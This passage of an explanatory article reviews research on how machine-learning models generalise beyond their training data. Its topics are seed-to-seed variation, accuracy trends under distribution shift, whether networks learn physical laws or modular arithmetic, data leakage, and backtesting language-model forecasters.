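| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The spread in accuracy between runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run one standard deviation above the average got about 22% of the pixelated images right, and a run one standard deviation below it got about 17%. With 50,000 test images, chance alone would produce a spread of less than 0.2 percentage points. The spread depended heavily on the type of corruption, and for brightness it was only about three times as large as on ordinary images.

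Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual images. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

More training data improved accuracy more than consistency. The researchers repeated the test with a larger network that other developers had first trained on about 300 million images. It averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, and the spread on those images fell to 0.8 points. On images with changed contrast, however, the spread was 1.9 points, more than double the smaller network's.

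Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in the training data but diverged on a fifth type. Two of them gave equally reliable risk estimates for the familiar cameras but clearly different estimates for the new one. Some extra spread was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. However, the difference was still hard to attribute to chance in a statistical test that accounted for the sample sizes (p = 0.007).

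The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Its ten versions seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall, but only one of four statistical tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The researchers called this analysis exploratory.

A genetic risk score is a much simpler model, a weighted sum over a person's genetic variants. Many variants are inherited together, so developers usually group them and use one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the groups. All of them did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Their performance varied far more on the "non-British" participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. The standard method of choosing variants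 was slightly better than random choice for the British group and no better for the other.

They also tested a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from blood tests, and they often order extra tests for patients who worry them. A model can therefore predict well partly from when and how often staff order tests, which may differ in another hospital. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and the versions had similar held-out scores. They then altered the records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

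Scores fell and varied more on the altered records. Of two versions compared closely, which differed only in their random seeds, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. The changes moved many predictions across the alert threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions. A hospital could not have learned this from the held-out score. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time of day matched the original held-out score, so at least that cue was unnecessary.

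Keeping the run with the best held-out score often does not help, because the differences between runs are largely due to luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of about 3%. Seeds differ much more in some other properties, such as certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. Across ten seeds, measured certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study of 50 seeds.

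### Accuracy on the line

These results might suggest that a held-out score says little about performance on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the opposite for many shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line:

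$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift but are the same for all models on the line.

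$R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the recollected ImageNet photographs. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and scored on their worst region in images from 2016 to 2018. The satellite test resembles forecasting, since the models had to work in years after their training data ended. Models with different designs, settings and training times fell on the same lines.

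The models still lost accuracy after the shift. If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, for example, models with held-out accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% would score about 72%, 88% and 95% on the shifted data. The ranking stays the same, and the size of each drop is predictable. The general bound of Ben-David and colleagues could not have predicted this pattern.

Miller and colleagues describe a simple mathematical setting that produces a line of this kind. Two classes of data form clouds of points around opposite centres in a space with very many dimensions. The shift scales the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the width of the clouds by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is nearly at right angles to the one a given classifier uses to separate the classes, so the push has very little effect and every linear classifier falls close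 to a line with $a = \alpha/\gamma$. The classifiers need not all fall near this line if someone uses one classifier's weights to choose the direction, much as the targeted shift in the random feature model harmed one network and spared the others.

The line also failed on some real data. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the shifted data come from a hospital not in the training set. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding plain random noise to small photographs also gave a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

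### Why both findings can be true

Miller and colleagues compared models from many different training procedures, so the held-out scores varied widely. D'Amour and colleagues mostly compared runs of one procedure, and the scores barely differed. This difference in range alone can completely change the correlation.

Suppose that shifted accuracy equals held-out accuracy minus ten points, plus a random error with a standard deviation of two points. If a hundred different models have held-out accuracies spread evenly between 60% and 90%, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.97. If fifty runs of one model have held-out accuracies with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the standard deviation of the random error is twenty times as large, and the correlation drops to about 0.05.

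So the line can help a developer choose between an old design and a much better new one, but it is almost no help in choosing which of fifty runs to use. How much runs differ also depends on the kind of shift. An $R^2$ of 0.996 leaves little room for differences, so retraining should produce only small surprises on shifts like that one, though it can produce very large ones on the tissue images. Miller and colleagues reviewed the image results of D'Amour and colleagues, including the weak evidence on skin types, and concluded that there was "no clear contradiction" with their own. They could not predict which shifts would produce a line.

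Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that models with higher accuracy on held-out data sometimes have lower accuracy on shifted data. They argued that earlier researchers had missed this because of the models they chose to compare.

The researchers used the tissue images again, this time retraining the last layer of ten networks with ten seeds each. They scored each network after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Among versions of the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences were small, so the researchers also trained 24,000 models with a method that encourages models to rely on different features from one another. In this larger set, the two accuracies rose together up to a point, and then accuracy at the new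 hospital fell as held-out accuracy kept rising.

The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The held-out scores were then nearly equal while the scores at the new hospital varied widely, which looks like pure underspecification. The same experiment can therefore look like either an arbitrary choice between equals or a real trade-off, depending on which models the researchers include.

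When there is a trade-off, as in the skin photographs with ink marks, a rule such as "stop training when the held-out score peaks" will select the wrong model. Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

### How an average hides the failures

Accuracy on the line, where it holds, describes average accuracy over all the shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT examined whether it also holds for parts of that data.

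The following invented figures show how the average can mislead. Model A was the more accurate of the two models at the first hospital, and both were then used at a second.

| Patients at the second hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 patients of one kind | 96% | 72% |
| 750 patients of another kind | 80% | 84% |
| All 1,000 patients | 84% | 81% |

Although Model A is worse for three quarters of the patients, it is better on average because its lead in the smaller group is large enough to outweigh its modest deficit in the larger one. If many models follow this pattern, a plot of average scores shows the familiar rising line, while a plot for the 750 patients alone slopes downwards.

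Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such groups without deciding beforehand what the members should have in common. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation program to search for a set of examples, of a chosen size, on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They checked the result on models left out of the search.

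In the chest X-ray data, the models were trained on images from several hospital systems and tested on whether they could detect any abnormality in images from another. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 over a selected set of 55,000 of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged central chest area. In a set of wildlife photographs, the selected images included animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out looked more like the training data, such as bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

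The largest set with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or below) ranged from 6% of the shifted data, for a collection of drawings and other pictures, to about 75%, for the chest X-rays. A widely reported figure comes from this range. Ghassemi told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The paper itself measures a trend across hundreds of models and doesn't show that the single best model came last on all those images.

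Another reason for caution is that the program searched for the sets that would show the effect. With so many possible sets, one might expect it to succeed on any data. Several checks count against this:

- Randomly chosen sets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.
- The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected sets were not just the hard cases.
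- The pattern survived, though it was weaker, when the models used for the search and those used for the check had entirely different designs.

The effect was small in some data. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive trend "is often" a result of averaging, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract. The effect was also absent in models trained on both images and text, which kept a positive correlation on the selected sets. The researchers do not count this as evidence of robustness, because those models either were not trained specifically on any of these datasets or may already have seen all of them.

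A hospital can use this method only after it has its own labelled images, because the program needs a record of which answers were right. Until then, it has to fall back on scores for subgroups that doctors already have reason to worry about.

A model's score on one shifted dataset is also a poor guide to its score on another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 versions of a language model a dozen stress tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and scores on different tests were mostly only weakly related. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues studied the same task with newer models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). They tracked scores on seven shifted datasets during training and removed the part that the held-out score could explain. In what remained, doing unexpectedly well on one dataset went with doing well on another for some models and badly for others. One model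 scored 86% on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained on at most 128 examples of the task, so the result may not apply to larger systems or other tasks.

### Two thermometers that disagree

All these comparisons require the right answers for the shifted data, which a forecaster doesn't have for next year. But anyone can check whether two models' outputs agree without knowing which is right. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) requires this kind of agreement from any model whose output people treat as a measurement. She defines a measurement as stable if all the models that a training process could legitimately have produced give about the same reading for the same observation.

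In her example, she trained two linear models to infer the temperature at an outdoor air-quality station from the station's other instruments. Both models used humidity readings, but each used a different selection of gas sensors. She trained them on data from an early period and tested them on a later one, after a gap in which the sensors' behaviour could drift. The models were interchangeable by the usual standards, with similar average errors, similarly reliable error margins and a similar rate of decline in accuracy when she added noise to the inputs.

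Yet the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature. To see how this fits with equal errors, suppose one thermometer reads two degrees too high on cold days and two degrees too low on hot days, while another does the reverse. Over a year with as many hot days as cold ones, their average errors are the same. But their readings differ by four degrees every day, and a scientist who replaced one with the other halfway through a study would record a change in the climate that did not occur.

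Žliobaitė's demonstration uses two simple models, with sensors she chose so that it would work. It shows that the usual tests can miss such a disagreement, but not how common the problem is. She also accepts that unstable models may still be very useful for prediction. For example, someone deciding only whether to wear a coat may not care which thermometer they have.

Checking agreement is useful in forecasting because it can be done before the outcome is known. The power company could run twenty versions of its demand model on an imaginary October heatwave and compare the forecasts. If the forecasts differ by 30%, some of them must be badly wrong. If they agree, the models may all be right, or they may all have learned the same shortcut.

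### What a difference between runs proves

When runs with equal held-out scores behave differently, the score is not enough to predict that behaviour. One of the fifty runs might still have learned the mechanism, but the held-out test could not identify which one.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how similar in meaning language models rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", to the same sentence about a man and about a woman. They then compared these ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across training runs and was only weakly related to accuracy on the ordinary task, so a model could score well without relying strongly on gender. However, a model with a weak correlation may still rely on other shortcuts.

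Agreement between runs also does not show that they learned the mechanism. The network that told stars from moons by their position would probably do the same on every run, because position was so easy to learn. Similarly, "accuracy on the line" could come from a shortcut that works in both sets of data. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that benchmarks collected from the real world may carry the same biases in the training and test data, so relying on those biases looks harmless.

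These experiments probably also understate the variety of models that could fit the data. In most cases, D'Amour and colleagues changed little besides the seed, while developers also choose a network design, a training schedule and a way of representing the data. Averaging the predictions of many runs is a common way to improve held-out accuracy, but it may not help on a stress test if most of the runs share a fault.

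To tell whether any run learned the intended rule, researchers need a test on which each candidate rule gives a different answer. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learn to label sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. They could learn to check that the brackets are properly nested, or just to count whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The shifted test contains only sequences such as ")(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested. A network that has learned nesting scores 100%, and one that has learned to count scores 0%. Researchers can build such a test because they know both rules in advance, which is rarely possible with X-rays or patient records.

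## Experiments in artificial worlds whose laws are known

In an artificial world, researchers know the true law, as they do in the bracket test, but they have richer data. They choose a law such as gravity, generate as much data from it as they need, train a network on the data, and check whether the network has learned the law.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The ellipses predict the planets' positions very well but don't explain them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force between any two bodies:

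$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, this law also covers falling apples and the changes that planets cause in one another's orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same step from orbits to forces. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions on solar systems it had not seen had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

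To test whether the network used Newton's law, the researchers had it predict the forces on the planets of our solar system. Someone who knows the law needs very few examples to work out the force on a planet all the way round its orbit. So they fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new dataset) using the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five did not include the distance.

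Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it applies different rules to different slices of the data. However, all five samples came from one network's predictions on one test set, and symbolic regression always returns some formula. The differences among the formulas are therefore better evidence that no short formula fits the predictions than that the network contains five separate laws.

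As a control, the researchers gave a very simple method the same examples, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression on its estimates found Newton's law in all five samples. The examples were therefore enough for a learner that started with the right variables, whereas the network had to work them out from the orbits.

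### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

The orbit network's result might reflect too little fine-tuning data. Vafa and colleagues varied the amount only in a separate experiment, with networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they increased the examples from 10 to 500, the transformer became much better at treating different boards differently (its score rose from 0.36 to 0.85) but worse at giving the same answer for identical boards reached by different moves (its score fell from 0.86 to 0.58). More data gave no clear overall improvement in the Othello experiment, and its effect on the orbit network is unknown.

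Experiments with the Othello networks also suggest that such networks learn what their task requires instead of the full state of the world. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, and the network's original task required only the legal moves.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning erased physics the network had already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45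 for a linear formula applied directly to the raw inputs. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term.

They also looked for the cause of the damage and found that fine-tuning on their data, in which every star had the same mass, weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It applies less to the larger test, for which Vafa and colleagues report drawing star masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's.

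Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. The probe found almost no trace of the correct energy in them, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because it taught the network to predict the energy during the test.

Probes also have a weakness, which Vafa and colleagues pointed out in the original paper. A probe may be able to recover many quantities from a network's internal values, but it cannot show which of them the network uses to make its predictions.

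### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data that interval 41 lies next to interval 42. The trained network's map of space was still rough, and a circular orbit appeared in it as four blurred clouds. Without reliable distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

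Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs, because otherwise small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two, since over a short time step $\Delta t$

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

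The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the sun through the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

When the network's input was two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When the input was 100 positions, the probe recovered the dimensions almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

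The Keplerian network made smaller errors over long stretches, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. A developer who chose between the networks by accuracy would have rejected the one that encoded Newton's force more precisely.

This result also weakens the case that the original orbit network had learned Newton's law. A probe can recover the force fairly well even from a network that seems to predict by fitting ellipses, so the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found is compatible with either method.

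Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls. They speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

### Networks that found a general algorithm

Some small networks have learned an exact general rule from examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to fill in tables of clock arithmetic, showing them part of each table and testing them on the rest. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, adding 10 to 90 gives 3. Each number was given to the networks as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

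In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the division table. It was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed for 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect after about a million. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. It is as if Mia had memorised the answers to the past papers, kept rereading them and eventually worked out how to add.

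Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly and got nearly all the others right after about 10,000 passes through the data. They examined its weights and found that it turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. Full turns leave an angle unchanged, so sums that go past the end of the clock wrap around correctly.

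The network does this at five different speeds of rotation, or frequencies. Leaving out the weights it gives to each frequency, its score for an answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

For the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1, so the total is 5. A single frequency may barely separate a wrong answer from the correct one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. But the same wrong answer scores −0.99 with $k = 35$, and its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.4.

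To check this explanation, the researchers deleted parts of the network's calculation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved its performance. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the network depends on the five frequencies to produce its answers.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the five frequencies and without them. The network first memorised the training pairs. The rotation algorithm then developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Held-out accuracy rose suddenly only in this last phase, so for a while the network contained a correct general algorithm but still had a poor held-out score.

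*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings produce different circuits for the same additions, and proposes that these circuits all implement a single, more abstract algorithm. So even a perfect score on every possible sum does not determine how a network adds. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the circular pattern emerges from random starting weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in much simpler methods, including linear regression, so a late jump in accuracy is not in itself a sign that a network has discovered something like the rotation algorithm.

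### A climate method compared with the equations

Santos Gutiérrez, Lucarini and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced-Order Models for Coupled Dynamical Systems*, compared a data-driven method with a derivation from known equations. Full climate models are slow to run, so scientists often keep a few variables of interest and approximate the effect of all the others. According to a theory developed by the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, the equation for the remaining variables $x$ has three parts:

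$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \underbrace{F(x)}_{\text{own behaviour}} + \underbrace{\eta(t)}_{\text{fluctuations}} + \underbrace{\int_0^t K\big(x(t-s),\,s\big)\,ds}_{\text{memory}}$$

$F(x)$ describes what the variables would do on their own, and $\eta(t)$ represents the fluctuations of the hidden variables. The memory term arises because $x$ affects the hidden variables, which later affect $x$.

One way to find these terms is to start from the equations for the hidden variables and assume that the two groups are only weakly linked. The data-driven method, Empirical Model Reduction, uses only records of $x$. It fits an equation to those records, then a second equation to the remaining errors, and so on until what remains looks like random noise. The extra equations account for the memory. Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues showed that both methods lead to the same structure, a stack of linked equations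 with noise, and compared the two numerically on a simple climate model.

Meteorological Technology International, a trade publication, reported that the study, published in the journal *Chaos*, showed that the program "in fact knows what it is doing". Santos Gutiérrez made a narrower claim in the same article, calling the result "some sort of physical evidence of why this particular data-driven protocol works". Empirical Model Reduction produces stacked equations because its designers chose that form, and the data determine only the coefficients and the number of levels. The study therefore gives a good reason to trust the form for systems with hidden variables, but it does not show that a general-purpose neural network would arrive at it on its own.

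### What decides whether a network learns the law

These experiments differ in how much the researchers built in and in how they looked for the law.

| Experiment | Built in before training | How researchers looked for the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits, Vafa and colleagues | Very little | Fine-tuned the network to predict forces | No force law |
| Orbits, Liu and colleagues | Continuous space and only two past positions | Fitted a linear probe | Force almost exactly recoverable |
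| Clock addition, Nanda and colleagues | Very little | Read the weights and deleted parts | General algorithm |
| Reduced climate model, Santos Gutiérrez and colleagues | The form of the equations | Compared the method with a derivation | Same structure |

Building in some structure helps, but the clock-addition network learned its algorithm without much of it. The variety of the data probably matters more. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in their simulation was an exact ellipse. A network that fitted ellipses could in principle have predicted all 10 million systems perfectly, and another 10 million would not have helped distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's. The network did no better when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which also move in ellipses. A simulation with planets heavy enough to disturb one another's orbits would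 be a fairer test. Richens and Everitt's theorem also suggests that variety matters, since it requires good performance under interventions, and these simulations included none.

Data and training time can partly substitute for each other. Power and colleagues found that when they trained on only 25–30% of a table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical training time by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other training methods. But for one complicated operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ on the 97-hour clock, the network only memorised its examples within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

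The clock networks' results do not show that the orbit network would have found Newton's law with longer training. In the clock networks, a general algorithm replaced memorised answers. Fitting an ellipse is already a general method for undisturbed orbits, so it is less clear why further training would replace it.

The form of the input also affects how accurate an agent's internal model is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained agents on simple simulated tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. Each agent contained an internal model that predicted the effects of its actions. Some agents that received only images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Agents that received positions and velocities had more accurate internal models. In one type of agent, the researchers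 removed the other trained parts and used only the internal model for planning. The rewards of the image-based versions then fell sharply on the pendulum and cart tasks, so the other parts had been compensating for a poor internal model.

### From toy worlds to large models

A single example from an artificial world can disprove a general claim. The orbit network and the image-based agents show that good performance does not require an accurate model of the underlying process. The clock-addition network shows that training on examples can produce more than memorisation or surface patterns. But none of these experiments can show how often either result occurs in large models trained on real data.

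The orbit network had 109 million parameters. *Harvard and MIT Study*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that the largest language models are about 10,000 times bigger and might succeed where a small network fails. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large models available in 2025. They gave each model the orbits in five solar systems, with ten true force values per system, and asked it to estimate the other values. Most of the estimates were poor. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

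Liu and colleagues found that enlarging a network's internal representation of each position improved its map of space only slightly, while using fewer symbols improved it greatly. Increasing size alone may therefore not make up for an unsuitable input format, though they varied size only in fairly small networks.

Results from clock arithmetic may also carry over only partly to natural data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual training set-up. Clock addition on 113 hours has only 12,769 possible questions and one exact rule, so once a network has learned the rule, no possible question falls outside its range. Most real systems have no such limit, and nobody knows their full laws. Weather is an intermediate case, because physicists know the equations of air flow well enough to check parts of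 a trained model's behaviour against them.

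## Tests for memorised and leaked answers

Researchers who build an artificial world know where every training example came from. With real data, information about the test answers can reach a model during training without anyone noticing. Researchers call this leakage. When it happens, a high score may only show that the model was trained on information about the answers.

Some leaks are basic mistakes in preparing the data. If researchers randomly split a dataset that has several X-rays of each patient, the same patient can appear in both the training data and the test, and the model may score well by recognising patients. An input can also reveal the outcome. A model that predicts pneumonia will appear very accurate if its inputs include the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

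Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed research that uses a model's score as evidence for a scientific claim. They found leakage in about 300 papers across 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat much older statistical methods, but the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. The survey collected errors that other researchers had already exposed, so it shows that leakage was widespread by 2022 but not what share of papers had it.

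### How a random split leaks the future

Forecasting has its own kind of leak. Suppose the power company has eight days of demand figures and a simple model that estimates a missing day by averaging the nearest known days before and after it. If no later day is known, the model repeats the last known figure. To test the model, the company can hold out two days at random, say days 3 and 6, or the last two days.

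| Day | Actual demand | Forecast with a random split | Forecast with a split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | (training) | (training) |
| 2 | 103 | (training) | (training) |
| 3 | 107 | 107.5 | (training) |
| 4 | 112 | (training) | (training) |
| 5 | 110 | (training) | (training) |
| 6 | 106 | 106.5 | (training) |
| 7 | 103 | (training) | 106 |
| 8 | 101 | (training) | 106 |

The average error is 0.5 with the random split and 4 with the split by date. The model is the same in both cases, but with the random split it uses day 4 to "forecast" day 3, which the company could never do in practice. A flexible model that has the date among its inputs can learn to fill gaps in the same way, even if nobody writes the averaging rule into it.

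A split by date removes this leak but may leave others. If each record includes the average demand for the surrounding week, the last training records contain figures from the test period, so developers often leave a gap between the training and test periods. Historical records can also be revised later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many financial databases no longer show the original figures, so a model tested on "1999 data" may be using numbers that no investor had in 1999.

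### Backtesting a language model

Leakage is especially hard to prevent when the forecaster is a large language model, because its training data include much of the public internet. Such a model can give a probability in answer to questions like "Will this party win the next election?" Checking these forecasts against outcomes can take months or years, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They choose a past date, give the model only information from before that date, and ask about events that have happened since.

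A model may answer a forecasting question correctly because its training text included the outcome. A question about who will win the 2022 World Cup tests forecasting only if that text ended before the final. Researchers therefore pick events from after the model's cutoff, the date when its developer says the training text ends.

Paleka and colleagues argue that stated cutoff dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. But when the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly output 15 November as the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. The researchers could not confirm that this was a leak, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in October and the answer might have been a guess. They suggest testing a model on events from after its release, since the weights of a released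 model normally do not change.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines do not enforce date limits well. Pages change without getting a new date, and the ranking of old pages reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. A forecaster reading those results in a backtest would have a hint about the pandemic that nobody had in 2018.

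The choice of questions can give away the answer even to a model with no knowledge of later events. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include this question because its answer is known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could have confirmed by 2025 is "no". A forecaster who knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by including a question only if they could have confirmed each possible answer by the date of the test.

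Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers rarely report what didn't happen. In one such set, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

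Paleka and colleagues argue that a backtest score could come from forecasting or from leaks, and that it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. They did not show that correcting these flaws would overturn any published result.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The cleanest solution is to ask about events that have not happened yet, because the answers cannot be in the model's training data or in search results. Two large public tests do this, and both compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters.

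Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots answer questions about the next few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the scores below. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

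| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

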